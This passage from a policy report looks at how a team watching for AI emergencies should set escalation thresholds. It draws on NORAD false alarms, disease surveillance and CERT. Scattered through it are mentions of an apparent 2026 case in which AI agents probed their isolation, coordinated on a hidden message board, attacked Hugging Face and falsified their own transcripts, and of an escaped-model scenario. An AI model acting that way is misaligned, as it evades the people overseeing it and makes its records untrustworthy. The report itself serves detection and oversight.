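| Weights of a listed model are missing; a model has given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; or an AI system is acting outside its limits and no developer has confirmed it can stop it | The developer's head of security (every frontier developer's, if nobody knows whose system it is) and the duty official | 1 hour, even if unverified | Call the deputies after 15 minutes; after 30, the team leader calls the minister's office |
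| Two signs from separate records point to the same system, or two incidents within 90 days seem to share a cause | The team leader and the developer's head of security | 4 hours | Call the deputies after 1 hour; after 4, tell the duty official |
| A continuing harm exceeds its tolerance | The developer's head of safety and the regulator | 24 hours | Call again the next morning; after 48 hours, the team leader contacts the head of the regulator |
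| A near miss reveals a weakness that other developers may share | The security contact at each developer | 24 hours | Try a second contact, and record who has not replied |
| One sign with a likely innocent explanation | The analyst on duty, who checks the explanation | 8 hours | If it is still unexplained, tell the team leader and the developer's head of security |

**Each message states what the team knows, what it suspects and when it will call again. Two people must agree in writing before the team closes a case in the first two rows. Old cases can be reopened at any time.**

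On 27 June, the second row would have applied to the probing and the agents' messages, which came from separate records. Anyone following the rule with access to those records would have had to tell OpenAI's head of security within four hours. The warning might have mattered, because the leaders responsible for detection still didn't know about the message board after the July outage. On 16 July, Hugging Face's announcement would have met the first row, and the team would have had to start calling every frontier developer within an hour. However, it is easy to write a rule that fits known events, and the second row's bar is low enough that it would also produce calls about harmless coincidences.

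## What do false alarms and missed alarms cost?

A team can set a lower bar for escalation if needless calls do little harm compared with missed emergencies. Volcanologists have worked on a version of this trade-off for years. If officials evacuate a city and the volcano doesn't erupt, people lose weeks of work, but if officials wait too long, people may die.

### When is it worth acting?

Suppose a step costs C whether or not the emergency is real. The emergency is real with probability p. If it is real and nobody acts, the loss is L. Taking the step prevents a share e of that loss.

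- If the team does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*.
- If it acts, it pays C and still expects to lose whatever the step can't prevent, which makes *C + p(1 − e)L*.

Acting is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. That happens when C is less than *peL*, which gives the rule:

*act when p > C ÷ (eL)*

*Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) develops criteria of this type for evacuations. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023) calls the threshold a "break-even" probability.

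In an example with invented numbers, L is $100 million. Waking an expert costs about $1,000 in overtime and a lost morning. This prevents no loss by itself, but it occasionally saves hours that decide the outcome, so let e be 1%. The threshold is then $1,000 ÷ $1 million, or 0.1%. Suspending a company's service for a day costs the company and its customers $2 million but prevents 80% of the loss, so the threshold for requesting a suspension is $2 million ÷ $80 million, or 2.5%.

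| Step | Cost (C) | Share of loss prevented (e) | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake an expert | $1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ask a developer to pause a test run | $100,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Ask a company to suspend a service for a day | $2 million | 80% | 2.5% |

A threshold of 2.5% means that the team should accept up to 39 needless suspensions for each one that stops an emergency. The team needs different thresholds for different steps. Using 2.5% for every step would mean not waking the expert for some signals worth checking, while using 0.1% would mean asking companies to suspend services on evidence that is wrong 999 times in 1,000.

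The rule also makes OpenAI's decision of 27 June look worse. The probing by agents on a hacking test was probably harmless, but that is a weak reason to carry on when a pause costs so little. With the numbers above, a 1 in 500 chance of a $100 million emergency would have justified a pause.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a team can often wait for more evidence. Waiting usually lowers e, which raises the threshold. If the suspension would prevent only 10% of the loss by the time the team is surer, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 20%. Once nobody can contain the escaped model in the earlier example, e for a shutdown is close to zero and no probability is high enough to justify one.

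### The value of a second check

Because emergencies are rare, even a good first check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the team receives 10,000 signals a year, two of them real emergencies, and its first check flags 90% of the real ones and 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1.8 true alarms and 100 false ones a year, so just under 2% of alarms would be true. That chance is high enough to justify waking an expert about twice a week, but too low to justify asking for a suspension.

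A second check that confirms 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms would leave about 1.6 true alarms and 2 false ones, raising the share of true alarms to about 45%.

| When the team asks for a suspension | Suspensions a year | Cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After the first check | About 102 | $204 million | $144 million | −$60 million |
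| After both checks | About 3.6 | $7 million | $130 million | $122 million |

A team that asked for a suspension after every first alert would do more harm than having no team, even though its filter is right about 99% of the signals. The second check makes the team well worth having, but it doubles the rate of missed emergencies, from about one every five years to about one every two and a half. In this example, the extra misses cost $14 million a year, far less than the $196 million saved on suspensions.

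These figures assume that the two checks are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the false alarms that pass the first check has a cause that also fools the second, such as an authorised hacking test that neither analyst knows about. About 12 false alarms a year would then pass both checks instead of 2, and only 12% of the remaining alarms would be true. If half had such a cause, only 3% would be true, hardly better than with one check. The team might still believe that the figure was 45%, because each check would look as accurate as before when tested by itself. A second analyst who reads the same log as the first therefore adds much less than an independent check would.

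### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

American missile warning in the Cold War relied on independent checks. Satellites looked for the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground tracked the missile. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up many harmless things. Duty officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre, assessed these detections in a series of conference calls with colleagues at three other command posts. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the calls from January 1979 to June 1980 in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

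| Type of call | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|
| Routine, for harmless detections and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| To assess a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, which brings in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, which brings in the President | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, lists a fifth threat assessment call, on 6 June 1980. Whether there were four or five, the system handled about seven routine calls a day with little disruption, and very few matters went beyond the duty officers. Of the other four threat assessments, two began with real objects, an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch, and two began with faults in NORAD's computers.

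On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents. Its briefing *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the President would have commanded a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Air Force then built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep tests off the live system.

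The second fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980 the chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, saw two missiles on its display and then more. Its duty controller sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

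Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the warning was false. The numbers changed in ways that no real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different attacks. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, which showed no missiles. This direct data was the most valuable clue, because the fault was in NORAD's message and more screens repeating that message added little evidence.

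Ending the alarm also caused some trouble. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. This automatically triggered other precautions, so the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

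The direct costs were small, but people disagreed about how dangerous the alerts had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June, since people had judged the data correctly and taken no irreversible step. GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators' view of the June alerts seems right on the facts, but both sets of false alarms came when no real missiles were in the air. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been more nervous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been worse. Hart and Goldwater also worried that the confusion after a false alarm might have prevented the command posts from dealing with a real attack.

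One repair worth copying required Strategic Air Command's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bomber force. Before June 1980, the officer had orders to alert the force at any sign of an attack.

### Swine flu, 1976

NORAD could end its false alarms within minutes, but the US government took ten months to end a much more expensive one. In early 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 of them, but health workers found no cases in the surrounding communities.

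*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account of what followed. Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, at the time. Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have delayed production by months. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed to offer the vaccine to the whole population, with a budget of $137 million.

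The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors began to find Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in vaccinated people, and most epidemiologists concluded there were more cases than chance would explain. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, and in February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

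Sencer and Millar still defend erring on the side of overreaction, though they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. They consider the risk of unnecessary costs minimal, at $137 million, or about $3 for each person vaccinated. That figure leaves out the people who fell ill and the damage to confidence in later vaccines. In March, officials were uncertain about C as well as L, because rare side effects show up only after very large numbers of people have received a vaccine.

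The campaign also treated two steps as one. Making the vaccine was fairly cheap and couldn't wait, but injecting millions of healthy people might have waited until somebody outside Fort Dix caught the virus. One member of the government's advisory committee proposed stockpiling the vaccine for this reason. Other officials feared that the virus would spread faster than anyone could vaccinate, which in the rule's terms means that e would have dropped quickly. Their fear was reasonable, and on the evidence of March 1976 it is hard to say who was right. By the autumn, with no sign of the virus spreading, the case for waiting was much stronger. Sencer and Millar note that making the programme a presidential initiative had made it harder to change or stop.

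### Do people stop listening?

After repeated false alarms from a warning siren in the town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus that she would wait to find out whether the next alarm was real. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. It would matter to an AI team even if false alarms did no other harm, because the team depends on other people to act.

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case, since about three in four in the United States are false. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area. They estimated that the odds of someone taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower where the county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher. They urge caution, partly because few of the people they contacted responded.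 They also cite Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which found 29% to 40% more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. That study compares casualties across the country, so it doesn't show whether anyone ignored a warning.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Many people underestimated how often the warnings were wrong, guessing that 39% were false when the average in their counties was about 87%. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would second-guess it. What people expect to do is weaker evidence than what they did last month, but this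 sample was much larger.

*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* describes a survey of 997 people in Japan, which also found that beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the true rate. People who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, whereas Lim and colleagues found that such people were slightly more likely to act.

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment in which people in Britain played ten rounds of a game for money. In each round they saw the forecast probability of an extreme season and decided how much to pay for protection. One group had false alarms in nearly half of the first nine seasons, compared with about one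 in seven for the group with accurate forecasts. The group with more false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but the stated probability had a much larger effect. Missed alarms made people pay more for protection, whether or not they had received a warning.

In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants used a forecast to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, while Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence that reducing false alarms doesn't improve compliance much. Both could be true if the effect is small.

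Professionals may cope with false alarms better than the public does. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on their own screens. A developer's head of security can similarly check an alarm against company logs, but a minister has nothing to check it against and may lose patience sooner.

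The team can include lost trust in the rule as part of C. Suppose that each needless suspension makes companies slightly less cooperative, so that the team prevents one percentage point less of the loss for the next year. With two $100 million emergencies a year, that would cost up to $2 million, as much as the suspension itself, and the threshold would double to 5%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI companies. The game in Britain suggests that giving the probability with every warning would be an easy way to limit it. If nothing happens, a warning that gave a 5% chance of a real emergency is harder to count as a mistake.

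### Estimating a loss that has never happened

Like BioWatch, the American network that samples city air for biological attacks, an AI team could work for years without a real catastrophe to estimate L from. Volcano research shows how much the estimate matters. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates evacuation thresholds for the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand's largest city. Officials should evacuate once the chance of volcanic impact reaches about 0.3% if a life is valued at NZ$4.46 million and the evacuation lasts a month. The threshold rises to about 2% if a life is valued at NZ$1.8 million and the evacuation lasts three months.

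Those answers differ by a factor of seven. For AI emergencies, reasonable people could differ by a factor of 10,000. Here are the invented thresholds again, with different values of L:

| Loss if nobody acts (L) | Threshold for waking an expert | Threshold for a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 25% |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | 0.0025% |

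A team could average the cost over several outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 emergencies of some type, 90 would cost $10 million each, nine would cost $1 billion each and one would cost $100 billion. The average is about $1.1 billion, but more than 90% of it comes from the worst case, which the team knows least about.

It is often easier to work backwards and calculate how large L must be for a step to be worthwhile. After one alert in the earlier example, when the chance of a real emergency is just under 2%, a suspension is worthwhile only if L is more than about $141 million, and people could disagree at length about whether it is. After the second independent check, the threshold falls to about $5.6 million. Someone who puts L at $10 million and someone who puts it at $100 billion would then agree to suspend the service. Because better evidence makes the guess about L matter less, there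 is good reason to spend money on a second source before spending it on estimates of L.

A harder objection is that the rule justifies any alarm if L is large enough. Sencer and Millar come close to this reasoning when they call the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". In the table, when L is $100 billion, the threshold for a suspension is lower than the base rate of 2 in 10,000, so the team would ask for a suspension after every signal, 27 times a day.

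The arithmetic is correct, so a reply to the objection has to examine the inputs. Anyone who really expects two $100 billion emergencies a year has an argument for banning the service. They should take it to a legislature, because if a team effectively imposes a ban through endless alarms, people will soon stop answering its calls. Very small probabilities are also mostly guesswork. No analyst can tell a chance of 1 in 40,000 from one of 1 in 4 million, yet with an L that large the decision depends on the difference. Whatever the estimate of L, a team could reasonably refuse to take a costly step without a second, independent sign.

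Acting can also do enormous harm. If the United States had launched missiles at the Soviet Union because of the faulty chip, C would have been a nuclear war, about as bad as the attack the warning system was meant to detect. When C is as large as L, the threshold is at least 100%, so no warning could justify the step under this rule. A large L is a much better argument for steps that have a small C and are easy to undo. The bomber crews started their engines on false alarms twice in four days, and shut them down again both times.

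## What does disease surveillance teach?

In the 1990s, public health agencies began to search the news for signs of outbreaks, which cost them little. Until then they had relied mostly on counts, such as the number of measles cases that clinics report each week. Counts work well for diseases that doctors already recognise, but a new disease isn't listed on the reporting form. Event-based surveillance, which includes these news searches, looks for reports of anything unusual, such as a local newspaper's story about unexplained deaths in one village. An AI team would work in a similar way, because it also has to catch things that nobody has thought to count.

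### From a news story to an alert

Software first collects articles in many languages, translates them, removes duplicates and scores each one for relevance. Analysts read what is left and ask whether the source is credible and whether the illness is unusual for that place and season. If a story still looks worrying, they send it to people who can check it with local health officials.

Several systems do this worldwide, with different mixtures of software and people. ProMED, which dates from 1994, relies on specialists to choose reports, comment on them and publish them openly. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has combined software with government analysts since 1997. GPHIN sends Canadian users a daily report, and sends users in Canada and abroad "alerts", which are links to articles that may merit further attention, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's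 *Independent review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which scans many sources, including ProMED.

All this worked quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review the WHO's member states had requested, describes what happened. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning. ProMED published a machine translation of the story, EIOS picked up the translation, and WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak the same day. The WHO also heard from Taiwan's disease agency, which had seen media reports, and from its own office in China, which had read a public bulletin from Wuhan.

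The news had three routes to the WHO, so the WHO was unlikely to miss it. But the routes didn't provide independent evidence that the news was true, because all three led back to the same health commission.

### One day to notice, 71 to act

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends its notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
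| 1–3 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information, then for formal verification; Chinese officials describe 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The WHO's emergency committee splits on whether to recommend declaring an emergency; Wuhan locks down |
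| 30 January | The WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

Counting from the Wuhan notices, the WHO took one day to notice the outbreak and 30 more to declare an emergency. A strikingly large number of governments then waited until March, after the WHO had begun to use the word "pandemic" 41 days later. Noticing took just over 1% of those 72 days. At OpenAI in July 2026, noticing took 98% of the time. (The count flatters disease surveillance a little, since doctors in Wuhan had been seeing clusters of unusual pneumonia in the second half of December.)

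The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, when the committee held its first meeting. It also criticises the WHO for telling countries only that the virus might spread between people. Given what doctors already knew about respiratory infections, the Panel argues, the WHO could have told countries to assume that it did until evidence showed otherwise. The Panel also notes that open data systems spread information almost instantly, while the international rules work more slowly because they require confidentiality and step-by-step verification.

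Making the declaration eight days earlier might not have helped much, because most governments did not act on it when it came. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It concludes that most countries neither appreciated the threat nor knew how to respond, and that "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than action. Waiting does little harm only if the same action will still work later. In the five days after the declaration, reported cases outside China rose from 98 to 176.

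The Panel's review of 28 national responses found that countries that moved early fared much better. This is limited evidence for the value of speed, because the Panel chose the countries partly by their death rates, and several of the successful ones had rebuilt their health agencies after the SARS epidemic of 2003. That preparation, done years before anyone raised an alarm, may explain much of their success.

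The default assumption is the most useful idea here for an AI team. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders could have assumed agents that had found one way around their isolation would find another, and paused the run until someone showed otherwise. Such an assumption can be wrong, as a similar one was about swine flu in 1976, so a team should start with steps that do little harm if they prove unnecessary.

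### Canada's alerts fall silent

GPHIN also spotted the Wuhan outbreak, on the night of 30 December. The next day, its analysts included the news in a special report to Canadian health officials, according to the Canadian radio station CJME's account of the official review's interim findings. But GPHIN sent no alert, and its foreign subscribers received only alerts. The review found that "some jurisdictions did not receive an early signal directly".

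In July 2020 The Globe and Mail reported that Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network had sent no alerts since May 2019, after its analysts lost the power to issue them without approval from senior managers. The health minister ordered an independent review the following month.

The reviewers found that the system had done its job of detection, but that this didn't mean it was operating as smoothly or clearly as it should. Their 36 recommendations are mostly about management. The reviewers asked the Public Health Agency of Canada to define GPHIN's purpose, connect it to the agency's other surveillance and set up an office for assessing risk. They also asked for better technology. The agency responded with plans to clarify and simplify how it decides to issue an alert, and an official later told a parliamentary committee that it had done so, according to openparliament.ca.

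The missing alert probably made little difference, since the WHO heard by three other routes within a day, but the rule was still a bad one. An alert was only a link to an article that might merit attention. Sending one was about as small a step as waking an expert, yet it needed the kind of approval that suits a much bigger step. The committee also heard that the agency was reviewing the word "alert" with foreign colleagues, including how much assessment an alert should contain. An AI team could avoid the problem by using separate names for "please look at this" and "we have checked this and it is serious", and by letting whoever is on duty send the first.

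When alerts stop arriving, people outside the system can't tell whether it has stopped sending them or has nothing to report. A subscriber abroad could have spent the second half of 2019 believing that GPHIN had found nothing. To prevent this, the team could send its contacts a weekly message even when it has nothing to report. NORAD's faulty chip incident shows why this message should not use the same format as a real warning.

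### Four questions and a short list

The International Health Regulations require nearly every country to report certain outbreaks to the WHO, and Annex 2 explains how to decide which ones. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text.

A country must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, or human influenza of a new subtype. For a longer list of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always answer the four questions below first. They must do the same for any other event that might matter internationally, even if nobody knows its cause. If at least two answers are yes, the country must report the event.

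The right-hand column shows how an official might have answered on 31 December 2019, knowing only what Wuhan's bulletin contained.

| Question | Wuhan, 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Probably: 27 people have pneumonia and nobody knows why |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Unclear: investigators have found no obvious spread between people so far |
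| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Possibly |

Two answers are enough, even if the other two are uncertain. This suits an emergency because officials can report an event before they understand it. Gomez and colleagues designed their AI criteria similarly, with a fixed list followed by questions.

The deadlines are less convincing, because a country can take three days to tell the WHO about an urgent report without breaking any rule. National officials have 48 hours to assess the report, then 24 hours after the assessment to notify the WHO. A slow assessment therefore delays everything after it, as it also does under European banking rules.

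The regulations work better for information from outside official channels. The WHO may use reports from anyone, and may ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the country rejects an offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO should pass the information to other governments. No AI team has a comparable right to an answer. With that right, a team could have had a reply from every frontier developer by 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack.

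Reporting an outbreak can hurt the country that does it, because other governments may close their borders or stop buying its goods. The fourth question covers this risk. The WHO therefore usually advises against such measures and publicly thanks countries for being open. AI developers who report early similarly risk lawsuits and lost customers.

Fixed lists also tend to describe the previous crisis. COVID-19 was not on the list in 2019, because no list can name a disease that nobody has seen. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which describes the Wuhan outbreak almost exactly, but the next outbreak may look different. If an AI team added message boards for agents to its list after July 2026, the correction would be sensible but limited in the same way.

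### A louder alarm

The amendments also created a higher level of alarm than the existing emergency. In early 2020, the highest alarm the WHO could raise was a "public health emergency of international concern", a phrase many governments apparently didn't recognise as an alarm. They reacted instead to the word "pandemic", which had no legal meaning in the regulations.

A "pandemic emergency" now has one. It is an existing international emergency that a communicable disease causes and that meets all of these conditions:

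- The disease has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of it.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of it.
- It requires rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The phrase "high risk" allows the WHO to act before hospitals are full. But a second level could make the first sound less urgent, and governments that waited for a stronger word in 2020 could wait again.

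The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, as Burci (2026) notes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. They don't bind the United States, which formally rejected them. South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, reports that a few other countries did the same, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health security. While countries were still considering the changes, the Independent Panel's co-chairs (2024) warned in *No time to gamble* that reform was too slow to prevent another pandemic as devastating as COVID-19.

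The new level was tested in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 17 May, two days after Congo announced the outbreak. This was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the emergency committee, according to WHO (2026). He decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, the committee agreed two days later, and he reached the same conclusion in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

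This was much faster than in 2020, but the outbreak had already been spreading for a long time. *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the WHO first heard of an unknown illness on 5 May, while genetic evidence suggests that the outbreak began in February. According to the Red Cross, a series of deaths had frightened people in the town of Mongbwalu since 30 March. Health workers had mistaken several early infections for malaria or typhus, which are far more common there. The Africa Centres for Disease Control blamed low "clinical suspicion" among them.

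Their mistake resembles the one OpenAI's responders made on 27 June. In both cases, the innocent explanation was more likely and was easy to check. By 6 October, Congo had 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Uganda did much better with the same virus. It postponed a religious celebration that can attract two million people, and by the August meeting it had gone a month without a new case. The comparison isn't a fair test of early action, because the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak was also at war. But Uganda confirmed its first two cases within a day of each other, when there were still few people to trace.

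### Seven days, one day, seven days

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for measuring how quickly countries detect and respond to outbreaks. To meet it, a country must detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete early response actions within seven more days. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and treating patients safely.

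Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 past outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Just over half met the target for detection, about seven in ten met it for notification and about half met it for response. Only about a quarter met all three, so a country could have respectable results at every stage and still be late in most outbreaks. Because the study was retrospective and used outbreaks with usable records, it shows that officials can measure these delays, but not whether having a target makes anyone faster.

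Detection time is the hardest part to measure, because nobody knows when an outbreak started until later. The first known patient in Congo's 2026 epidemic fell ill around 24 April, and the WHO heard about the outbreak 11 days later. But US researchers think an animal may have infected the first person in mid- to late February, which would mean detection took between nine and eleven weeks. A team could honestly report 11 days and later turn out to be badly wrong, so it should recalculate old results as it learns more.

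OpenAI also missed the disease standard in July, taking about eleven and a half days to notice its agents' activity against a target of seven. An AI emergency probably needs targets in hours rather than days. Seven hours to notice, one to notify and seven to respond add up to 15, which would have fitted into both the 24-hour and 36-hour windows in the invented example of the escaped model. Nobody has tried such a target for AI. The exact numbers matter less than recording how long each step took in every incident and drill, so that the team can see which delay to work on.

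Public health officials want to go faster too. In October 2026 WHO announced a strategy to enable every country, by 2030, to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours of their appearance. That goal looks very ambitious after Congo's experience in 2026.

### BioWatch, and alarms nobody could interpret

The United States also tried to detect biological attacks directly. In 2003 it launched BioWatch, a programme that eventually placed air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Workers collected the filters by hand, and laboratories tested them for genetic material from a few dangerous microbes. Results came 12 to 36 hours after a microbe reached the sampler.

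GAO reported in 2015 that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results by the end of 2014, about one a month. None came from an attack. Most had detected genetic material that was really there, so they were not laboratory errors in the usual sense. Some of the microbes BioWatch tests for, or their harmless relatives, live naturally in soil and animals. Before acting, a health official needed to know whether the microbe was alive, whether anyone had released it on purpose and whether anyone was going to fall ill, and the test could not show any of these.

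According to a 2012 Los Angeles Times investigation, city officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine because of a positive result. Under the break-even rule, a positive result never raised the probability of an attack enough to justify an expensive step. It could only prompt a round of phone calls, and the network cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

A negative result from BioWatch wasn't very informative either. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what the system could detect in real conditions, so officials could not say how strongly a clean filter suggested that there had been no attack.

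An AI team could easily build something similar. Suppose a cloud provider agreed to flag every server that calls a commercial model thousands of times an hour without a break. The flags would be accurate, but nearly all of them would point to ordinary business software. Before switching on such a monitor, the team should decide what second check would pick out the dangerous cases and who could do it in time. If the only available check is to ask the customer, the team should think hard about whether it wants the flags. It can also test the monitor by running a harmless agent and seeing whether the provider notices.

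### Where the comparison breaks down

Disease surveillance can work from public sources because sick people are hard to keep secret. They visit clinics, their neighbours talk, and reporters write about funerals. By contrast, the early signs of the July attack were almost all in OpenAI's logs. A public reporting system like ProMED would work much better for AI harms that spread among many users than for an attack like that one, since users post about such harms.

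Another difference from disease is that AI systems and the people who misuse them can deliberately hide what they are doing. Attackers can read a published watch list, and OpenAI's agents had worked out how to falsify their own transcripts. The team therefore has reason to keep some of its indicators private and to prefer records that the AI system can't edit. Governments sometimes conceal outbreaks, which is why the International Health Regulations allow the WHO to act on unofficial reports. The team has similar reason to act on unofficial reports about AI companies.

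Doctors also use case definitions, which are agreed rules for calling a patient a suspected, probable or confirmed case. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones when the WHO declared the Ebola emergency in May. About 97% of the cases were therefore unconfirmed. The WHO could act without claiming certainty because everyone knew what each term meant. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which also gave it a clue to the true scale.

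AI has no such definitions, but a team could write some. A suspected case of an AI system acting outside its limits might require one record, such as a login with credentials that nobody gave the agent. A probable case might require a second record from another organisation, and a confirmed case might require a developer to match the activity to a particular run. Under these definitions, the Hugging Face attack would have been at least a suspected case on 13 July and a confirmed one on 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, so a team that waited for confirmation would have responded a week late.

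Laboratories are the part of disease surveillance that is hardest to reproduce for AI. Chinese scientists had sequenced almost all of the new coronavirus by 2 January 2020 and had a test for it by 10 January. Any competent laboratory with a sample could then check the result, whatever a government said. The nearest equivalent for AI is to replay a scenario and see whether the model does the same thing, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. A replay can show what a model tends to do, but showing that a particular copy broke into a particular server requires the developer's logs. Outside researchers read OpenAI's logs at the company's invitation, and their report came out 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

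## What do cyber incident response teams teach?

Anyone whose computer is infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has a copy to study. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first famous worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It broke in through flaws in common programs and by guessing passwords, and it infected the same machines so many times that they slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that was little more than a guess. Programmers at Berkeley had a partial fix by the next morning.

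Getting the fix to other people was harder. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the emails explaining what to do. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning with instructions in the early hours of 3 November, but it took more than a day to get through. System managers had no central number to call, so they phoned whoever they knew. Nobody was responsible for working out which of the circulating fixes could be trusted.

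Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT). Its staff answered a phone line at all hours, collected reports, contacted software makers and published advice. They couldn't order anyone to do anything, and an AI watch-and-response team would probably start without that power too.

### Contacts, labels and lists

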